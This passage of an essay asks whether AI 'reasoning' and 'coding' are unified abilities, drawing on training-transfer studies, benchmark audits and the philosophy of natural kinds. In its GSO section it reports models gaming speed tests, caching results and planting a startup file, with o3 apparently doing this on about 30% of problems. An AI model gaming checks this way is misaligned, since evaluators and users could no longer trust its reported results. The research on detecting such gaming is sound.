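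Both groups suspect that maths improves with almost any practice because the models' pretraining had already included so much of it. Neither group varied the pretraining text, but Zhao and colleagues did. They trained some models on a full collection of about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and others on versions with either the maths or the pure code replaced with more of the other text.

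Training on pure code did not make the models better at reasoning in general, contrary to a common belief. Including it lowered maths scores by 14% on average, relative to models trained on other text instead. Including maths raised scores on competitive programming, by 37% on one benchmark, but lowered scores by 17% on a test of predicting what code does, and slightly on HellaSwag. These effects come from dividing a fixed training budget, so they don't show that code would harm a model with an unlimited budget to train on everything else too.

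Zhao and colleagues suspected that training text helps because of its visible structure, such as subgoals, separate cases and checks. They trained a simple program to distinguish code from ordinary text, used it to find the maths documents that looked most like code, and increased those documents' share of the maths training data. Scores rose by 23% on MATH and by 48% on a set of olympiad problems, but fell by 6% on the easier GSM8K. So even mathematical reasoning may not respond to training as one ability. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA agreed closely once every model had had equal practice, but both tests are fairly easy, so this is little evidence about olympiad problems.

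### New ability or easier access?

Even when training does carry over, the model may not have learned anything new. It may only have become more likely to use an ability it already had. Researchers try to separate the two possibilities by giving a model many attempts at each question. If it has probability p of being right on each attempt, its chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, called pass@k, is

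pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an untrained model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the base models they started from. Across several model families, in maths, coding and problems with images, the trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than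 its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, whereas training it to imitate a stronger model can add new ones.

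Later work has qualified this conclusion without overturning it. With 1,024 attempts, maths training raised the score of Cheng, Huang and colleagues' Qwen model on a planning task called BoxNet from 34% to 51%. It lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 90% to 83% and raised it on the 2025 AIME from 77% to 83%. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to two problems. The BoxNet result is more convincing, and it came on a task where the model rarely succeeded before the maths training.

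Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble adding abilities because a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues addressed this by finding problems at the edge of what a model could do in 256 attempts and giving it worked solutions to 20 of them before further reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas it fell by 0.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The worked solutions therefore seem to have made the difference, with reinforcement learning then making the new methods reliable.

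These results weaken one argument for a single reasoning ability. If practising knights-and-knaves puzzles mainly gets a model to use mathematics it already knows, the gain in maths doesn't show that the puzzles and maths require the same skill. Similarly, a student who learns to manage their time may do better in both chemistry and French exams, even though the subjects require different skills.

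### What the subjects might share

The habits that training draws out could be what different kinds of reasoning have in common. The best evidence comes from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, by Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026). They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned some maths, trained it further on only four types of grid puzzle, and tested it on 100 very hard olympiad problems, with 32 attempts at each.

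The untrained model solved 16% of the problems. Imitating worked solutions to the puzzles raised this to 23%, and reinforcement learning on the puzzles raised it to 29%. Adding a reward for unusual correct solutions raised it to 36%.

To find out why, the group trained a classifier to label each passage of the model's written steps as planning, computing, checking, backtracking and so on. Before the puzzle training, the model checked its work about once every ten maths solutions. Afterwards it checked four times per solution, and it began to try hypotheses and abandon them when they failed. Ordinary reinforcement learning then cut hypothesising by 70% and backtracking by 80%, because the model had become good enough at the puzzles to need them less. The reward for unusual solutions brought both back, and the maths score rose further.

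Habits such as checking and backtracking are a plausible common cause in Boyd's sense, since they could improve planning, proofs and puzzles all at once. But the worked puzzle solutions came from a DeepSeek reasoning model with extensive maths training, so they may have carried some of its mathematical style. Each step of the improvement also amounts to only six or seven problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a simple theory of when such habits help. Let S be the strategies that training favours and M the strategies that work on a new task. In their idealised model, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on the new task becomes

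P(S and M) / P(S)

where both probabilities describe the model before training. Suppose a model works backwards from the goal 20% of the time, tries cases one by one 30% of the time and answers from memory the other 50%. If maths training favours the first two strategies, its chance of working backwards rises from 20% to 40%, which helps on a planning task that requires it. Its chance of answering from memory falls from 50% to zero, which ruins it for trivia. The same training can therefore help one task and harm another, without any change in how well the model carries out each strategy.

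The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.7 different strategies per question, down from 3.2 before training, across 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. About 13% of its responses used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question, though the untrained model might have used some of these if given more attempts.

A model may also drop a good habit on a harder version of the same task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a 7-billion-weight model a short program and its output, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. For example, a program might replace each digit with its remainder after division by five, so a 2 could have come from a 2 or a 7. After reinforcement learning, the model was right about 90% of the time on programs it had never seen, and usually worked backwards step by step.

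When the output had a different length from the input, accuracy fell to 6%. The model mostly guessed whole inputs until it ran out of space, although it could clearly work backwards and these problems most needed that method. Adding easier problems with only one correct answer to the training nearly doubled how often it worked backwards on the harder tasks. Whether a model "can reason" on such a task may therefore depend on a detail of its training that no benchmark category reflects.

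### Uneven reasoning in current models

Leading models have large gaps too, though they may be less uneven than small models trained for an experiment. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and planning in 2025 under the ten-domain scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5's successors on Craftax, a game where the player must explore nine floors, gather resources and prepare for later dangers. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward, and 15.8% when it could think for longer.

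Those scores came from a version that shows the map as a grid of symbols. The same model scored 3.7% with pictures and only 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out where things are rather than planning what to do. A planning score from one format would be a poor guide to planning in another, even within the same game.

The averages cover only five games each, and the maximum reward is hard to reach. GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4% of it in a single exploratory game, so the gap may be closing quickly. Still, full marks on a short planning test did not imply success at a long task that requires planning.

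### One kind, several, or several made into one

People who believe that reasoning is one kind can point to training that improves performance in other subjects. Training on puzzles with no mathematics in them improved olympiad scores. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a small model on 100 games, and it then did better on a collection of reasoning problems than copies trained on maths or code. On this view, checking, backtracking and working backwards are the core of reasoning, and each subject adds some tricks of its own. Maths training does little for knights and knaves puzzles, they would say, because few maths problems teach the trick of assuming that a speaker is honest and looking for a contradiction.

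That is a reasonable defence, but it can excuse almost any failure unless its supporters say in advance which tasks need only the core. The view that reasoning is several abilities needs fewer such defences. Training can take a model from 21% to 98% in one sort of logic and leave it below 10% on other logic puzzles. Adding maths can lower science scores, and the copy of a model that is best at maths can be the worst at coding. If the abilities in a cluster are supposed to strengthen one another, these do so only sometimes, and in some cases only in one direction. The main weakness is that most of this evidence comes from small models and short training.

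Developers can also make initially separate abilities occur together by training one model on all of them. Yang and colleagues trained a model on maths, science and logic, and it scored 80%, 40% and 95%. Three models that each specialised in one subject scored 83%, 38% and 88%, so combining the subjects reduced performance very little. If every developer used such a mixture, a model's maths score would predict its skill at logic well, even though training on one does little to improve the other.

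Among the 32-billion-weight models that Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared in 2025, a high maths score did not indicate skill at logic. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best at maths, scored 47.5% on the 2024 AIME but 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which clues about neighbours determine who lives in which house. The group's own model, Guru, was trained on six subjects and scored 34.9% and 45.2%. The zebra scoring gives partial credit, so even random answers should earn more than 0.5%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Even so, a customer who relied on maths scores to choose a model for logic would have chosen the wrong one.

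Training on a mixture of subjects could teach a model something it can use in a new subject, as well as separate skills for each. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested their Guru models on LiveBench, a varied benchmark they had not trained for. The 32-billion-weight Guru scored 34%, against 28% and 29% for two models trained mainly on maths. The 7-billion-weight version scored 19%, slightly less than a model trained mostly on science and maths. LiveBench contains maths, coding and logic, so the larger model's lead may come from subjects it had practised.

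## Is coding one ability?

In a typical coding test in 2021, a language model had to write one short function. By 2026, coding tests also required models to speed up large pieces of software, or to make changes that a project's own programmers would accept. The newer tests may be better measures of the same ability, or they may measure different abilities that are also called coding.

### Writing a short function

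HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, gives a model a description of a short Python function and runs tests on the code it writes. GPT-4, from 2023, solved 67.0% of the problems with one attempt at each. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in March 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Ng reported a score of up to 95.1% for the older GPT-3.5 when it worked in repeated steps. If an older model can score that high, the test has little room left to separate better ones.

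In *Coding Evals*, a talk about building such tests, Jain (2025) describes two other problems with short exercises. First, the checks can miss errors. One task asked for the items two lists have in common, in sorted order, and a program that never sorted them still passed. Second, websites such as Stack Overflow and GitHub are full of similar puzzles with solutions, and developers train models on those sites. Scores could therefore rise even if no developer deliberately trained for the exercises.

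To deal with leaks, Jain created LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding newly published problems. One DeepSeek model solved roughly half of the problems published before September 2023 but only 15% to 20% of later ones. Jain says DeepSeek released the model that month. Harder problems could also cause a drop, but it should come at the same date for every model, whereas a drop caused by leaks should come after each model's own training ended.

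These changes made evaluators better at checking whether a model could turn a precise description into a short program, but the task itself stayed the same.

### Fixing a bug in a real project

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real software, with tasks taken from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a written report of a problem, called an issue, and the project's code as it was before its programmers fixed that problem. The model has to produce a patch, which is a change to the code. Two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, check that the patch fixes the problem and that it hasn't broken anything else.

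HumanEval specifies the function the model has to write. In SWE-bench, the model has to find the faulty lines in a large project and work out from a complaint what the software should have done. Someone could be excellent at the first task and very bad at the second, so SWE-bench measured something HumanEval had left out.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, because the issue description was vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented the result as a more reliable measure of the same ability, which seems a fair description.

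METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the best models solved between 40% and 52% of the Verified tasks in early 2025. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models, and a PR (pull request) is a proposed patch to a project. The best scores were around 70% to 75% by August 2025 (METR 2025), and the record was 80.9% by February 2026. Many of the training environments that developers buy closely resemble the benchmark, so models had plenty of relevant practice in this period. It is unknown how much of the rise came from that practice.

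In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, citing flawed tasks and leaked solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers check each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs for flaws. They found serious problems in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The most common problem was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that gave the function another name would fail. In other tasks, the tests covered features that were not described in the issue.

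Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. If no model can solve the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it is 83.6%. Scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's decision, and this slow progress may reflect the flawed tasks more than the limits of the models' ability.

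Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the project in question, had added the setting in about version 4.1. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month gain, though earlier models may have solved some of them.

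OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have given hints, but OpenAI checked the worst cases for this. The test shows that each model had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised its score.

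A Django expert would also know about `edit_only`, and a customer who uses Django might want a model that does. But this knowledge wouldn't help with a company's private code, which no model has seen. A high score on SWE-bench Verified had become a better measure of skill on a dozen famous projects than of skill in software engineering generally.

### Longer tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has the same basic design but longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

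The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 of the tasks. The most common problem it found was that the tests were too lenient. One task was to let people register for a website without an email address, but the tests supplied an email address every time. Another task's tests had been wrong in the original project, so only an incorrect patch could pass.

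OpenAI later reached a similar verdict in its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review backed by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could account for most of those passes, since they were the engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the tasks. Copying could also explain some of the passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past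 changes.

Other long tests involve different work. GSO, which Jain helped to build, has more than 100 tasks in which the software already works and the model has to make it faster. A patch counts if the software still behaves correctly and the patch achieves at least 95% of the speedup from a human expert's patch. The model can run the speed test any number of times, which gives it many chances to exploit the test. Some models stored old results for the software to look up. Others added a file that altered a separate piece of software when Python started. Jain says o3 tried something like this on about 30% of the problems, so the team had another model read the patches and flag suspicious ones.

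GSO tests different work from HumanEval, as well as harder work. Jain points out that programmers used to ask a model to finish a line and now ask it for tens or hundreds of lines, so tests have to cover new kinds of tasks. The change revises the category in roughly Tsou's sense, because writing short functions well is no longer enough for a model to count as good at coding. The models' progress helped cause the revision, since nobody would have asked a 2021 model to speed up a large program. But that progress had many sources, including general improvements, and the same revision could have happened even if developers had never trained toward HumanEval.

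### Passing tests and writing acceptable code

All these benchmarks rely on automated tests, but in real projects, programmers called maintainers decide which patches to accept. A patch can pass every test and still be confusing, undocumented or badly organised.

In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's patches passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged that none was ready to use. The four that had passed the tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of work, on tasks that took people an average of 1.3 hours. The table shows how common each problem was in the patches.

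| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, patches that passed the tests had nearly as many problems as patches that failed. Four patches are far too few to show that whether code works is unrelated to how well it is written, but they give no sign of the close connection we would expect if coding were one ability.

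METR's 2026 study was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier and approved only 68%, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

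The comparison between models is better evidence on whether coding is one ability. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Still, METR found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and found that Sonnet 4.5's main advance over Opus 4 was in quality. So code quality can differ a good deal between models that pass the tests on about the same number of tasks.

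The model had one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not claim to have found a basic limit on what models can do. If telling the model to follow the project's style were enough to close the gap, the model would already have had the ability but not used it. Researchers could easily check this by repeating the study with such an instruction.

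Training toward tests is an obvious possible explanation for the gap between passing tests and being accepted. If developers reward patches only for passing tests, they are not training models to write better documentation, and the gap should grow as training continues. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, but the result was only just distinguishable from chance. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a margin of error several times as large.

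The choice of standard greatly affects how people describe progress. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes if success means passing tests, and about 8 minutes if it means maintainers' approval. METR considers these estimates less stable than its main result.

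Evaluators have begun to build benchmarks that test whether maintainers would accept a patch. In June 2026, the software company Cognition published FrontierCode, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote acceptance requirements, spending over 40 hours on each task. Hyrax (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part. FrontierCode's tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the gap between this score and the 80% scores on older benchmarks may not reflect code quality alone.

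This looks more like a feedback loop than the move from short functions to whole projects does. Developers trained models on tasks that tests could check, models became good at passing tests, and evaluators then stopped accepting a passed test as proof of good coding. The weakest part of this account is the claim that training caused the gap between passing tests and writing good code. Programmers cared about readable code long before language models existed, so the tests may always have left it out, and evaluators may have noticed only once scores were high enough for the omission to matter.

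METR warns that open-source maintainers' standards may also change as AI agents write and review more of their projects' code. If only machines read the code, for instance, a project might stop asking for comments that help people. Maintainers would then accept more of the models' code even though the models had not improved.

### Do the tools belong to the ability?

The HumanEval score that Ng reported for GPT-3.5 measured the model together with a harness, the software that lets a model call tools, look at the results and try again. GPT-4 scored far lower without a harness, even though most people considered it the better model, so the harness made more difference than the choice of model.

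If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a reliable test shows whether it succeeded, four independent attempts raise its chance to 94%. In practice, extra attempts help less because some problems are much harder than others. But a model that writes poor first drafts can still do well if it or its tools can detect that they are poor.

One reason to leave the harness out is that it can be replaced in an afternoon. Ng's figures don't show that GPT-3.5 was better at coding than GPT-4, because GPT-4 might well have done even better in the same harness. A fair comparison would give both models the same tools. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a model tested before and after that date could get two different scores without having changed. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the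 Center for AI Safety, also describes the computers used, because hardware might affect the results.

On the other hand, human programmers also run their code and fix what breaks, and we test them with their computers. For SWE-bench and GSO, a score without tools would be close to meaningless, since the model could not even search the project. The combined score is also the useful one for customers who buy products such as Claude Code and Codex, because the developer supplies the model and much of the harness together.

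Lulla and colleagues distinguish the part of a harness built into a coding agent from the part users add. They also describe a further layer, which programmers began to call loop engineering in June 2026. A programmer designs a system that starts agents on a schedule, or whenever something breaks, and checks their work, so the programmer doesn't have to type requests. The group found such systems in 217 of the 36,710 software projects it searched, but no systematic evidence for the benefits that enthusiasts claim.

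Shared tools could make coding abilities occur together. A harness that makes it easy to search files and run tests should help a model fix bugs, speed up programs and translate them into another language. Boyd's theory allows for outside mechanisms like this, but this one would be fragile, because a company could give a model a good harness for fixing bugs and a bad one for everything else.

### A cluster or a job title?

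The main argument for treating coding tasks as a cluster is that they share three things. They use the same few programming languages, so a model that learns Python for one purpose can use it for others. They also share training data, since a public software project typically contains the code, its tests, bug reports, and programmers' discussions of fixes. Finally, a program can check much of the work by running the code, so many different coding tasks suit the same kind of reinforcement learning.

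Automatic checking probably explains the most about which abilities improve together. If shared data were enough, documentation and style would improve along with working code, because public projects contain many examples of both. Judging from METR's patches, they don't reliably do so. If automatic checking is the main cause, only the parts of programming that tests can grade should improve together. The other parts should start to improve with them if developers find a good way to grade those too, for example by having another model judge how readable a patch is.

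The alternative is that "coding" is more like a job title. A software engineer writes functions, tracks down bugs, documents programs, reviews colleagues' work and monitors running systems. Employers hire one person for all this because the tasks come up together, and people who can do one have usually had to learn the others. A model is trained differently, so it might be good at any one of these tasks without being good at the rest.

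OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model for its users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures and a broader one: on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

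The 46% figure would mislead a manager who wanted an agent for either job. Watching a training run also may not count as coding, since the agent may write very little code. The TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) uses the phrase "core software engineering" only for the task with the low score.

Coding could be a single ability despite the gap between 79% and 25%, because serving code may be harder. A single scale like the one Ho and colleagues fitted allows for tasks that differ in difficulty. OpenAI's researchers also chose which work to delegate, and might have given agents only the simplest monitoring and the most tedious serving code. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the rise since March.

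If coding were several separate abilities, models would rank differently on different programming tasks. If one company's agents were better at monitoring and another's at serving code, no single scale could describe both. METR's comparison of GPT-5 with the Claude models is a small example, because the models tied on passing tests but differed on quality. Nobody has published a similar comparison for a wide range of programming jobs, at least not one that gives every model the same tools.

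The training experiments on reasoning don't fill this gap, because they included code as one subject among several and could not show whether practice at one kind of programming helps with another. A more useful experiment would train a model only on fixing bugs in Python projects, then test it on speeding up programs, writing documentation and building software that serves models. If coding is one ability, the model should improve at all of these, including documentation, which no test rewarded in training. If coding tasks are grouped together because they can be checked automatically, the model should get better at speeding up programs only to the extent that this uses the same skills as fixing bugs, and its documentation should barely improve.

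## Can a category that developers shape still be real?

Some philosophers would conclude that coding is not a natural kind if coding tasks go together only because developers train for them together. They would argue that natural kinds do not depend on how people classify things. Capability categories do, because developers train models toward the categories they have named. Better test scores could not answer this objection, which is about where the categories come from, not how well they predict.

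In *Interactive Kinds*, Khalidi noted that many accounts require natural kinds to be independent of minds and not to arise from our classifications. But this requirement rules out capability categories only if it is right and if those categories depend on classification in the way it forbids.

### Does it matter that people made it?

Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, argues that real kinds don't have to be independent of minds. Dogs and polyethylene exist because of people, and they are as real as anything else. Beliefs and pains could not exist without minds, so requiring mind-independence would make them as unreal as unicorns. Tigers could not exist without life, and nobody thinks that makes them less real.

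In Khalidi's view, whether a kind is real depends on whether causes or conventions link its properties. An atom of lithium-7 has atomic number 3 and mass number 7, and its density, melting point and conductivity follow causally from those two facts. Officials, by contrast, decide the conditions for being a "permanent resident". If a legislature required permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater, they all could, but sociologists would have no reason to study the connection because the law would have created it.

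Khalidi sorts social categories by how much they depend on people's thoughts about them. A recession can happen even if nobody has the concept of one. Money exists only if people have the concept of money, but a banknote that falls unseen from the printing press through a crack in the floor is still money. A person becomes a permanent resident only when an official decides that they are one. Khalidi thinks recession and money could be natural kinds, but permanent residence mostly could not.

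Coding is more like money in that programs wouldn't exist if nobody had thought of programming, but a model can write them whether or not anyone has classified it as good at coding. If models that are good at fixing bugs also turn out to be good at speeding up programs, that is a discovery, because the meaning of "fixing bugs" doesn't guarantee it.

A category based on a chosen score is more like permanent residence, a legal status whose requirements a government sets. Suppose a regulator defines an "advanced coding model" as any model that scores at least 80% on a certain benchmark. All advanced coding models will then score at least 80%, but this tells us little about them because it follows from the definition. The regulator could double the number of advanced coding models by lowering the threshold to 75%, without any model changing.

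Even a category like this can acquire causal links. Some may exist before the category is defined. In ancient Athens, resident foreigners probably already traded, served in the army and could not own property before the constitution of 508/7 BCE made their status official. The regulator might likewise have chosen 80% because models above that score could usually complete real projects. Other links can develop later. Almost all of the 1.8 million immigrants who arrived in Canada in the 1990s settled in its 27 main urban areas, though that was not part of the definition of an immigrant. If companies bought only models above the threshold, and developers used the income and feedback to improve those models further, advanced coding models would come to share other properties besides their score.

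Conventions are harder to spot inside a combined score. If a reasoning score is the average of five uncorrelated tests with equal variance, each test will correlate with the average at 1/√5, or about 0.45. If one of those tests measures planning, someone could report that reasoning predicts planning, when the correlation arises only because planning is a fifth of the reasoning score. Correlating planning with the average of the other four tests would give the correct answer of zero.

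*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reviews a similar dispute among philosophers about artefacts. Some deny that kinds of artefact are real, because an artefact's function does not depend on what it is physically made of. Others think that some kinds are real if their members share both a function and an operational principle, meaning the way the parts work together to achieve the purpose. A sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time, but they work so differently that knowing why a sundial stops working at night does not help explain why a watch stops. Writing working programs is also a function, and two models that do it in very different ways may have little else in common.

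### Causing a cluster and defining one

Developers' classifications affect what models can do, but causing something is different from making it true by definition. Khalidi quotes a 1989 passage in which Boyd draws this distinction. Boyd's realist must accept that adopting a theory or a set of concepts has effects in the world, but denies that it makes some further contribution, "logical, conceptual, socially constructive, or the like", to the causal powers of the things under study.

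Suppose a company decides that planning counts as reasoning, and therefore trains its next model on planning. The model would still plan just as well if all the company's staff then forgot the category. The category of advanced coding models, however, depends on people remembering the regulator's 80% threshold. If everyone, including the regulator, forgot it, no model would belong to that category, though every model would work as before.

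The argument against capability categories therefore uses "depend" in two senses. It is reasonable to say that a natural kind can't depend on classification in the way that the 80% category does. But most capability categories depend on classification in the way that dogs do, which is no reason to call them unreal. *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) makes a similar point about particles that exist only because physicists produce them in colliders. Even a strict realist can accept that such particles form a natural kind, because realism allows minds to cause a kind's members to exist as long as minds don't determine which groups are natural.

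Khalidi doubts that Boyd's distinction is precise enough, because nobody has explained clearly what minds would have to contribute, beyond causing something, to stop it from being real. Minds arguably do more than cause beliefs and pains, yet beliefs and pains are real. Khalidi therefore prefers to ask whether causes or conventions link a category's properties.

A category can change both because the models change and because evaluators redraw it. Suppose the average correlation among reasoning tests rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in two years, but evaluators have also stopped counting some of the tests as reasoning. If the new models' average correlation on the original list of tests is 0.6, about half the rise came from changes in the models and the rest from redrawing the category.

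### Developers as breeders

If developers can cause a cluster to exist, their shared aims might also be the homeostatic mechanism that maintains it. Dog breeding is the closest precedent. *You talkin’ to me?* explains that breeders mate dogs only within their breed and select them so that each breed looks fairly uniform. Official breed standards also describe typical behaviour. Great Danes weigh about 30 times as much as Chihuahuas, so anyone who knows a puppy's breed can predict a good deal about the adult dog, and can do so reliably because breeders agree on what they want.

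Breed is a less reliable guide to a dog's temperament where breeders have different aims. *Differences in Trait Impulsivity Indicate Diversification of Dog Breeds* compared 716 Border Collies with 445 Labrador Retrievers. Impulsivity differed less between the two breeds than between show and working lines. All the differences were small, but they suggest that someone who wants a calm dog should ask about the breeder's aims as well as the breed.

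AI developers also share many aims. They have customers who want working software, and they often buy training environments from the same vendors. As long as that continues, skill at one kind of programming that developers train for should help predict skill at the others, even in a new company's models. This is a causal link between properties, so the category would be real by Khalidi's criterion. But it would contain only the skills that developers want. METR's maintainers found that models could be equally good at passing tests and still differ in the quality of their code, much as dogs of the same breed can differ because one breeder bred them for shows and another for herding sheep.

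A cluster that developers maintain therefore supports fewer predictions than one with a cause inside the models, and developers may not maintain it for long. Reynolds observes that regularities in a population depend partly on "relatively stable environmental institutions" such as schools. Developers are less stable than schools, because a company can change what it trains for from one model to the next. However, a company that stopped training its models to code would lose customers, and its managers would probably reverse the decision. In Slater's thermostat example, competition is a reason to trust that someone will switch the power back on. That reason is fairly strong for coding, which sells, and weaker for something like moral reasoning.

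### Kinds that change without warning

Hacking thought that looping makes categories too unstable for reliable prediction, and critics such as Tsou replied that some of the things people classify stay stable anyway. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, thinks both sides worry too much about stability. Water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure falls, but this doesn't make it hard to study, because scientists know how the boiling point changes. Some interactive kinds are harder to study because they change in ways nobody foresaw, and Laimann calls these kinds capricious.

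The rapid progress of AI models does not by itself make capability categories useless either. According to the philosopher Ron Mallon, people can have knowledge of a changing kind if their theories improve faster than its members change. Laimann calls this the "hare-and-tortoise" account and gives bacteria as a counterexample. In thirty hours, one bacterium can grow into a population in which every letter of the genome has mutated thirty times. Biologists do not improve their theories that fast, but they still understand bacteria because they can grow them under controlled conditions and draw on what they know about species that change more slowly.

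A stable category can be badly misleading. Laimann's main example is the history of research on men and women. People expected the sexes to differ in character and ability, and raised children accordingly. Scientists then observed the resulting differences and concluded that they were natural. When feedback stabilises a category in this way, a mistaken theory looks successful, and investigators miss the evidence of error they would have if the feedback had disrupted the category.

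The same thing could easily happen with reasoning. If evaluators treat a correlation that training produced as evidence that reasoning is one ability, developers have even more reason to train deduction and planning together. If a few large companies later decide to train planning only for office work, the correlation could disappear within a year, and evaluators could not have predicted this from the earlier scores. This is a serious objection to relying on a category that depends on developers' training choices, even if the category is real by Khalidi's criterion.

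Laimann explains such surprises by describing many human categories as hybrids of a "base kind" and a social status. The base kind "unemployed" consists of people who are available for work and have none. Being unemployed also carries a stigma. Researchers studying why unemployed people have worse health mostly looked at things like lack of money and routine, so they overlooked evidence that the stigma itself does harm.

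In AI, a category such as coding gives status to skills more than to models. Once people count a skill as coding, companies spend money on it, vendors sell practice tasks for it, and evaluators write tests for it. An equally valuable skill that nobody counts as coding may get none of this. How people classify skills is therefore one of the main reasons models have the skills they do, and an evaluator who looks only at what models can do will miss it.

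Laimann allows that interactive kinds can be natural kinds. Dogs qualify, because people understand well enough how breeds change. Social statuses are harder to understand. Historians have several explanations of why the Stonewall riots of 1969 led to a gay liberation movement, but they can't repeat the events to find out which is right. AI researchers are better off because they can train a small model twice, with and without planning problems, though they can't repeat a company's decision about what to train for next.

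Whether a capability category is capricious may also depend on who is using it. A developer's staff know what they are training the next model to do, so they might not be surprised when its planning falls behind its deduction. Outside evaluators usually find out afterwards. If developers published what they were training for, their categories would become more reliable for everyone else, even if the models stayed the same.

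### Shared futures

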